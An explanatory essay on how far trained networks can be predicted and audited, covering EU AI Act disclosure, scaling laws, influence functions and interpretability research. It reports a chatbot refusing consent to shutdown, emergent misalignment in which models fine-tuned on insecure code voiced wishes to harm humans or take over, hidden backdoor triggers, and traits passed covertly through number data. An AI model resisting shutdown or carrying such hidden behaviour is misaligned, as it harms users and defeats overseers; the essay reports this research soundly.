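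The glass box claim relies on the knowledge in the last row. White-box access doesn't include it, so an auditor could have every weight and still know nothing about the training data.

Much of what white-box access makes possible doesn't require reading the network, in the sense of knowing what its units represent. A computer can calculate how a small change to each input would affect the output, and follow these *gradients* to an input that makes the network fail. Auditors can also give a model a little extra training to see whether it reveals a harmful ability it hadn't shown before. Companies may fear that their weights will leak, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any process on a model without being able to copy it.

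Auditors with only black-box access can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a harmless answer may just mean that a filter worked. A company that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, which is compatible with the view that they need more. Such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, whereas a description of the training process may not settle how the finished system behaves. Auditors with documents but no access to the system would be like someone who knows how a network was trained to compute XOR but can't tell which of the possible networks the training produced.

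### What European law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators some outside-the-box access to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must prepare technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. Under Annex XI, it must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model was designed to optimise. It must also describe where the training data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it. This covers most of the training recipe and many of Kroll's questions about design.

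The public receives much less. Developers must publish a summary of the training content, using a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary lists large public datasets and describes the types of content, which helps copyright holders check whether developers respected their rights. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission will not perform "content-level audits". The summary might show that a model was trained on a certain collection of photographs, but not that all the wolves in it stood in snow.

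The duty to publish a summary began in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies received requests because they had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Other requests asked about security, monitoring and independent evaluations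 of models. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If a company's written answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly, so regulators don't have to judge it by its documents alone.

### Good behaviour under new conditions

A network that behaves well in tests may behave badly when conditions change. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

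(1 − p)ⁿ.

A network that fails once in 1,000 times has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Passing all 3,000 is therefore fairly good evidence that a network fails less often than that, but only on inputs like those in the tests.

Casper and colleagues warn that ordinary tests often miss *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off. If the trigger is one of a million six-digit codes, 3,000 tests with different random codes have a 0.3% chance of including it. Kroll points out that, even if nobody intends harm, the world may drift away from the data a system learned from, and recommends measuring the system's performance regularly. These measurements can detect a failure only after it has begun.

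A check on every decision, like the one in the mortgage example, can catch a forbidden refusal even if the network has never seen a similar customer, because it doesn't depend on old test results. But the norms can also fail in new conditions. Aler Tubella and colleagues consider capping mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate. The bank can charge 6% when that rate is 4%, but has to lend without interest when it falls to zero.

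Reading the network might reveal a problem that no test has found. But researchers also test their readings on particular inputs, and a reading that fits those may be wrong about others. Knowledge of the training data can sometimes warn of a problem. The developers of the skin cancer network trained it mainly on pictures of white skin, and Sullivan notes that it is unreliable on other skin tones. Someone who knew only what was in the training pictures would have had good reason to expect this, but not enough information to predict which moles the network would get wrong.

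## What training data and architecture predict about a trained model, 2020 to 2026

Knowing what was in the skin cancer network's training pictures allows only a vague forecast of its behavior. Before training a large language model, developers can often use its size and the amount of text it will learn from to estimate numerically how well it will predict text on average.

### Forecasting the average error

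A language model's *loss* is its average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error is −ln p. The error is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss falls in a regular way as models grow, a pattern known as a *scaling law*. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their losses:

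L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even it can't guess every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

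The team concluded that Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, was too big for the amount of text it had learned from. With about the same computing power, they trained a smaller model called Chinchilla on more text. The formula gives these values for the two:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
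| E | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| A/N^α | 0.0521 | 0.0835 |
| B/D^β | 0.2512 | 0.1632 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9933 | 1.9367 |

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−1.94), or about 14%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher at predicting text in all 19 parts of a large text collection and on a wide range of other tests. Chinchilla has about four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, so predicting its performance required extrapolating beyond the fitted models.

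Under the 2020 law, the best use of ten times the computing power was a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier work's practice of reducing the size of the training steps on the same schedule however long a model trained, so a scaling law can mislead developers who change something it doesn't account for, such as that schedule.

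The Chinchilla formula needed correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data from 240 of the training runs by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the software had stopped searching for the best constants too early, which the original team confirmed, and that rounding had made the fit worse. The published constants implied using about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla.

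For Chinchilla, the corrected constants give a loss of 1.97, close to the earlier 1.94. But the unavoidable part of the loss rises from 1.69 to 1.82, and the part due to limited training falls from 0.16 to 0.08. Since different breakdowns can give nearly the same total, a good forecast of the loss is weak evidence for an explanation of where the loss comes from.

Forecasts also get less accurate the further they extend beyond the runs used to make them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to some training runs and tested it on others that used up to 50 times as much computing power. The formula fitted well when all the runs were included, but its predictions got worse as the gap in computing power widened. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. When both formulas were fitted to a restricted part of one collection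 of runs, the new formula's error on the furthest predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but with the full collection the two were about equally accurate.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is now mostly of historical interest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget, and that many developers instead train smaller models on far more text because these models are cheaper to run.

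Scaling laws support the glass box claim, since developers can use them without reading the network. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents α and β from the data and architecture alone. To make a forecast, developers have to train a series of small models and measure them. They do something similar with the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps. In networks set up in a certain way, the best learning rate stays almost the same as the network gets wider, so developers can find it with a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it in a wide one.

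### What an average leaves out

The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so a large change in one kind of behaviour can leave it almost unchanged. Suppose one token in a million answers a question about medicine doses, and the model's probability for the correct answer falls from 50% to 1%. The loss rises by ln(50)/1,000,000, or about 0.000004. Nobody would notice this in a loss of 1.94, even though the change in the answers could matter to a patient.

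Training data sometimes determine much more than a network's average behaviour. Simon and colleagues describe image generators that had quite different architectures but learned from the same pictures. These generators turn random noise into images, and when researchers gave them the same noise, they produced nearly identical images. This is some of the best evidence that data shape what a network does more than architecture does. The two XOR networks, which behaved differently despite sharing a recipe, might have led people to think such agreement on particular outputs was impossible.

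Still, nobody could have sketched those images from a description of the training pictures. The prediction came from another trained network. Researchers need a different tool to find out which parts of the data are behind a particular output.

### Tracing an output to training examples

*Influence functions* estimate how a model would have changed if its training data had included one more or one fewer example. Retraining the model for each example would measure this directly but would take far too long. The method comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

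A model with a single weight θ shows how the shortcut works. It always guesses θ, its error on a number y is ½(θ − y)², and its training data are 2, 4, 4 and 6. Training sets θ to their average, 4. To estimate the effect of adding an example, one divides the slope of the error on that example by the curvature of the average error, reverses the sign, and divides by the number of examples:

change in θ ≈ −(1/n) × slope/curvature

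If the new example is 14, the slope is 4 − 14 = −10. The curvature is 1 and n is 4, so the estimated change in θ is 2.5. Retraining would move θ from 4 to 6, a change of 2. The estimate improves as one example becomes a smaller share of the data. With 1,000 numbers that average 4, the estimated change is 0.01 and the true change is 0.00999.

A network's curvature is a table with a row and a column for every weight. For 52 billion weights, the table would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it too large to store or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it by treating the layers as unrelated and building each layer's part from two much smaller tables. This let them apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

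In one of their test cases, a chatbot refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared only short phrases with this answer. One was about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew not to leave, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

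Grosse and colleagues concluded that such answers come from imitating similar behaviour in the training text, not from sophisticated planning. The passages make this plausible, but the calculation left out the chatbot's further training, called *fine-tuning*. The researchers could also search only a fraction of the original training text, so they may have missed more influential passages.

They also found that a passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a sentence that mentions "the capital of France" and then "Paris" could have some influence, but one that mentions them in the reverse order would have almost none. Someone searching the training data for that fact would probably count both sentences.

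The mathematics assumes that training ended at a single best set of weights, but large networks usually stop training before they reach a minimum, and many sets of weights may be equally good. Grosse and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as the effect of a small adjustment that keeps the weights near their final values. Retraining from scratch may have a different effect.

Later tests gave mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in the approximation, training that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not lead to a matching change in behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025) was more encouraging. It used training data with planted errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy", removed the ten most influential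 examples for each name, and trained the model again. This reduced false answers more than removing examples chosen by simpler methods. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of real changes to the data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most carefully controlled test, in *Under the Influence*. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without sentences that had a certain property. One such property was containing a word like "anymore", which normally needs a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". At the larger model size, the model trained on the full collection preferred the correct sentence in 86% of test pairs, and the other did so in 54%, close to chance. The removed sentences had evidently taught the model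 this rule, so a good attribution method should find them.

The researchers counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the relevant property. The best results were 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", about 50% for the rule about "anymore", and 30% for words like "himself". A plain keyword search found sentences with such words perfectly. Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

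Facts were harder to predict from training data. A model trained on Wikipedia knew roughly 660 of the facts that had enough support in its data. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. A new model trained on the remaining text still knew roughly 400 of the 660. It also got some answers right that the first model had got wrong, perhaps because removing "Warsaw" left one fewer wrong answer to compete with "Prague". The filter missed some mentions, and the questions had a fixed list of possible answers, which makes guessing easier. Even so, someone who finds the sentences that state a fact can't assume that those sentences taught it to the model.

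*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of tracing methods like these. They work backwards from an output that somebody has already seen, but two discoveries in 2025 concerned behaviour that few people would have thought to look for.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as one would expect. But when people asked it about other subjects, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

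Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that 20% of the original model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the results were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour, so the comparison with a model fine-tuned on secure code is more important than either number. Only the model trained on insecure code became misaligned in this way.

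Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the same effect on all six tests. They then tried 12 models whose weights are public. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed their trust. One model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

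Another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10. The researchers trained each model twice with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training. Here is how much lower the insecure version scored than the secure one, for the five models that showed an effect:

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
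| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two showed a clear effect both times. For the other three, knowing the data, architecture and objective would not have been enough to predict whether a given run would show a significant effect. Larger models were more susceptible overall, but with so few models it is hard to separate size from other differences between them.

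The timing suggests that stopping training early could prevent the misalignment. With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill after 8 of about 40 training steps, but it was still no more misaligned than the secure version and became so only later. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, the researchers could stop early enough to avoid it and keep at least 90% of the skill. They couldn't stop GPT-4o partway, but much smaller training steps removed about three quarters of its misalignment with little loss of skill. Both methods give useful control over a network's behaviour without requiring anyone to read the network.

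Stopping training early works less well when the training data are closer in meaning to the bad behaviour. When the data were medical advice, it prevented overgeneralisation to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had already found that the effect isn't limited to code. Wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice did so slightly more often than obviously wrong advice.

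The size of the effect depends a good deal on how people measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a model's measured misalignment rate depends on the questions, the judge and the threshold for a bad answer. Models with similar rates can behave badly in quite different ways, and a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned.

The data suggests a reasonable explanation in hindsight, but that explanation would have been just as easy to give if all 12 public models had become misaligned, or none of them. Quietly giving insecure code to someone who asked for help harms them, so the examples fit both "write code with security flaws" and "be an assistant who harms people". The data for the classifier that confused snow with wolves also fit two patterns.

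### Preferences passed on through numbers

The insecure code at least had something bad in it that a careful reader could find. In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in the same year, a person could read all the training data and find nothing relevant. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment in four steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model some trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats.
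2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as requests to continue a sequence of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on these answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example which animal it likes best.

The student often says it likes cats, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the original team found this reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model. Related traits may also spread. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to give both the teacher's favourite answer and similar answers.

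Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the student and teacher having started from the same weights. A tiny network shows why this could matter. Suppose one weight w affects both the numbers a model writes and how much it likes cats:

number output = c × w
liking for cats = d × w

The teacher starts with w, c and d all equal to 1. Fine-tuning it to like cats raises w to 1.2, so its number output also rises from 1 to 1.2. A student with the same starting weights learns to copy the number output by raising its own w to 1.2. Its liking for cats then rises to 1.2 too, although it was never trained on anything about cats. If a student starts with d = −1 instead, copying the numbers moves its liking for cats from −1 to −1.2. The same data now push the trait the other way. (In both cases, c and d stay fixed during the student's training.)

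*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also holds that teacher and student must share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small language models that share some parts of their history but not others. They compared each group of students with control students that had learned from the numbers of a model without the preference. The table gives the results for one family of models, all with 160 million parameters:

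| What teacher and student share | Students that liked the animal more than every control did | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing starting weights helps a lot but isn't necessary. Even the lowest percentages were far above chance in statistical tests. The last column covers only the successful students, so it exaggerates the average effect. Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between different architectures.

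In these small models, the teacher passed on much of its preference through how often it wrote each number. The researchers recorded the first number in each of the teacher's answers, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The order of the numbers was now random, but the new sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In another family of models, they passed on only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments with chat models, shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect, so the signal may take different forms in different models.

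Researchers also disagree about the role of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, but Tang and colleagues observed it when they trained all of a model's weights.

Subliminal learning shows that "knowing the training data" can mean knowing only what the data contains or also knowing where it came from, and the glass box claim requires both. Someone who sees only a list of numbers has no reason to expect that a model trained on them will love cats, but can now predict this fairly well if they also know that a cat-loving copy of the same model wrote the numbers.

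Predicting what a student will learn may require knowing about its teacher's training data, as well as the teacher's preference and the student's own training data. In one version of the experiment, the teacher acquired its preference for an animal from written documents, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Moving the statements about the animal from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about as strong but substantially reduced how much of it the student picked up.

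### A false claim or a young theory

Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning show that the glass box claim was false in 2025 as a general statement about prediction, because people had the training recipes and were still surprised by the results. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is less affected, because they recommended looking for understanding in the recipe but did not claim that people already had it.

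Later findings are more favourable to the claim. Within about a year, researchers had found that model size and training time affect emergent misalignment, and that shared starting weights strengthen subliminal learning. They found this by varying the models and their training and observing the resulting behaviour, without having to read the networks. A developer who plans to fine-tune a large model on flawed code now knows what to test for and when to stop training. But known surprises give little warning of new ones, which people would need a theory to predict.

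Simon and colleagues hope for a theory they call learning mechanics, and some of its results already follow from the learning rule. When a network trains on all its data at every step, with step size η, the curvature of its error tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.01 and λ is 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step halves the distance. If λ is 250, the factor is −1.5 and the distance grows. The distance starts to grow once λ passes 2/η, which is 200 here. This explains why the curvature doesn't keep rising, but for realistic networks nobody can yet explain in detail why it rises at all.

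Results like this apply to many networks because they don't depend on what a network is learning. For the same reason, they don't help predict the effects of training on insecure code. Simon and colleagues accept that such a theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, the study of mechanisms inside networks to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They think all three will be necessary. Emergent misalignment seems to belong mainly to the last two.

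Two of their open questions are more relevant to the problem. One is how to describe the structure of natural data such as human language. The other is whether networks tend to learn the simplest solution that fits the data, and what "simplest" would mean. Good answers to both might explain why a model trained on insecure code sometimes becomes malicious in general instead of only writing insecure code. Simon and colleagues expect that a theory can answer such questions within a decade, and they reply to sceptics that other sciences also took decades to develop. This comparison is more a reason for patience than evidence that these particular questions have simple answers.

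Early evidence suggests that emergent misalignment is partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the test questions before its narrow fine-tuning, and used them to predict, to some extent, which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. They didn't have to interpret the activations, but they did have to record them, so the prediction relied on more than the training data and architecture.

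## Reading neurons and features, 2020 to 2026

Interpretability researchers record a network's activations and try to interpret them. They usually collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and propose a meaning for the unit that fits those inputs. Then they predict how the network's behaviour will change if they raise or lower the unit's activation, and test the prediction.

Working out what h₂ means in the XOR network takes a minute, because there are only four inputs to try. In a network with thousands of units, a person sees only a small sample of the inputs that activate each one, and several meanings may fit that sample.

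### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, was the first large network that researchers tried to read in this way in full. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set out their approach in *Zoom In*. They claimed that networks contain understandable features, that the weights connect these features into understandable *circuits*, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

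One of their circuits detects cars. A unit in a middle layer has strong positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its field of view and from a wheel detector in the lower part. A single weight means nothing on its own, but once the units at both ends have been named, it can be read as a relation between two things a person can check, here "a car has windows above wheels".

Other units were harder to read, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic* because it seems to have several unrelated meanings. The car detector was also puzzling, because its signal appeared to spread into dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was saving space by using the dog neurons to represent cars as well, and they called this *superposition*.

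### Three features in two numbers

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons. Treat the two activations as a point on a plane, and give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their numbers are added together. To detect A, a later unit multiplies the two activations by A's two numbers, adds the results, and turns a negative total into 0, as ReLU does. It can do the same for B and C.

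| Features present | The two activations | Result for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. Two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. If each appears in half of inputs, that share is 57%. Most passages of text have nothing to do with cats, cars or court proceedings, so a language model has plenty of rare features to store.

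*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a tighter example, in which two neurons represent five concepts as the corners of a shape. If the shape is a regular pentagon, neighbouring concepts' directions are 72 degrees apart. One concept at full strength then makes each neighbour appear present at about 0.31 of full strength, and the network has to subtract that much to avoid confusing them.

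In the three-feature example, neither neuron has a meaning of its own. The second is positive for B, negative for C and zero for A. But the directions do have meanings, so a network can be read through its directions even when its individual neurons can't be interpreted.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. Suppose two neurons represent just two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own and the features don't interfere. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts one feature on each axis.

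### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. Anthropic (2023) trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, on the activations of a 512-neuron layer in a small language model. The autoencoder turns the layer's activations x into a list f, usually a longer one, with one number per feature. Then it tries to rebuild x from f:

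f = ReLU(Wx + c)
x̂ = Vf + d

Each column of V is one feature's direction. Training adjusts W, V, c and d to make the following as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a charge on active features, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few for each input, and λ sets the size of the charge. (Researchers also have to limit the lengths of the columns of V, since otherwise training could reduce the charge by making the features tiny and the directions long.)

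When only A of the three features is present, x is (1, 0). Because the three directions sum to zero, f = (1, 0, 0) and f = (2, 1, 1) both rebuild x exactly. The penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which correctly shows only A as present.

The same penalty also causes errors. If λ is 0.2, setting A to 1 gives a total loss of 0.2, but setting it to 0.9 gives only 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so the autoencoder will understate A. If A and B often occur together, a fourth feature that points halfway between them can reconstruct the pair with a penalty of λ instead of 2λ. The autoencoder may then learn a feature for "A and B" even if the network only uses them separately.

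Researchers choose λ and the number of features. Anthropic tried between 512 and 131,072 features for the same 512 neurons, so there was no single list of features to discover. Later, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its chatbot, Claude. When researchers raised the feature's activation, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant. This effect on Claude's behaviour is good evidence that the label is correct.

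Many other labels were less exact than they looked. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that people thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Teams that mapped the same model got different features, and using the maps for tasks such as detecting lies generally worked no better than simpler methods.

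Autoencoders also leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, considered what happens when researchers insert an autoencoder into a language model, so that the later layers receive the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

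Research papers often used a measure that made the damage look smaller. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.94, which rises to 10 if the layer's activations are set to zero and to 2.14 if the autoencoder's output replaces them. By this measure, the autoencoder has "recovered" 97.5% of the loss. But the published Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.14 for a model trained with about a fiftieth of the computing power. The missing 2.5% could therefore include much of what makes a large model better than a small one.

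*The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as saying that a large part of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific safety problems directly.

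### Tracing a rhyme

In March 2025 Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs* to show how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. The graphs trace how features influence one another while the model processes one prompt. The method uses *transcoders*, relatives of the autoencoder. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) explains that a transcoder usually learns to reproduce the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, using only a few features at a time. With transcoders in place of the neurons, researchers can calculate how much each active feature adds to later ones and draw the strongest links as a graph from the prompt to the next word.

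TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a test in which Claude continued the line of verse "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit", were already active at the break between the two lines. The researchers had expected Claude to pick one word at a time and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

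That alone would be weak evidence of planning, since a carrot might well activate a feature for rabbits in a poem that didn't rhyme. So the researchers altered the activations at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the next line with "habit", and when they added "green" instead, it ended the line with "green". The activity at the line break therefore influenced the last word of the next line. Claude's training data may explain why it can rhyme, but nobody could have learned from the data that it picks the rhyme before it starts the line.

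That explanation covers only one couplet. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs describe a replacement model that approximates the original, so researchers have to confirm what they find by altering the original model.

### Cammarata's reversal

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, rejected the conclusion he and Olah had drawn from InceptionV1. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the network's polysemantic neurons, and that people can read most neurons directly, without an autoencoder.

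The cat-and-car neuron was the most famous example. Cammarata had seen the grid of images that activate it hundreds of times but had never spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common, according to the essay, which thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. They seemed to share a V shape, since a cat's face narrows towards the chin and the front of a car can have a similar outline.

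The new reading, "V shape", is better than "cats and cars" because it predicts the neuron's responses to pictures that contain neither. The neuron responds to the faces of foxes, V-shaped flames and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

Cammarata also reinterpreted the circuit that seemed to store a car signal in dog-detecting neurons. If the network were storing the signal there, some later unit should recover it from those neurons' combined activity, and Cammarata says none does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

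Experiments with new networks support this account. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that developers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If shortage of space caused superposition, those neurons should have mixed unrelated things.

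An earlier paper, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), applied autoencoders to the early layers of the original network and found curve detectors that were missing from the set known from individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. So even if the best-known mixed neuron has one meaning, reading InceptionV1 one neuron at a time can still miss features.

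For most other cases that look polysemantic, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron learns to detect new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. Another neuron responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

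### What counts as one main job

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text, and the researchers scored the predictions against the real activations. By their most generous measure, they could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons, or about 5,200.

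Cammarata's newer estimate of about 70% is also for GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, it comes from a random sample of 500 neurons and newer AI tools. The sample is large enough to give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But the model's weights have not changed, so its neurons did not become any clearer between the two counts. Either the tools improved or the standard became easier to meet, and probably both. thezvi warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

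| Network | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A machine-written explanation passed the most generous test | 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning | About 70% of neurons sampled |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job | About 90% of neuron poles |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Two related jobs | About 7% of neuron poles |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Not yet understood | About 2% to 4% of neuron poles |

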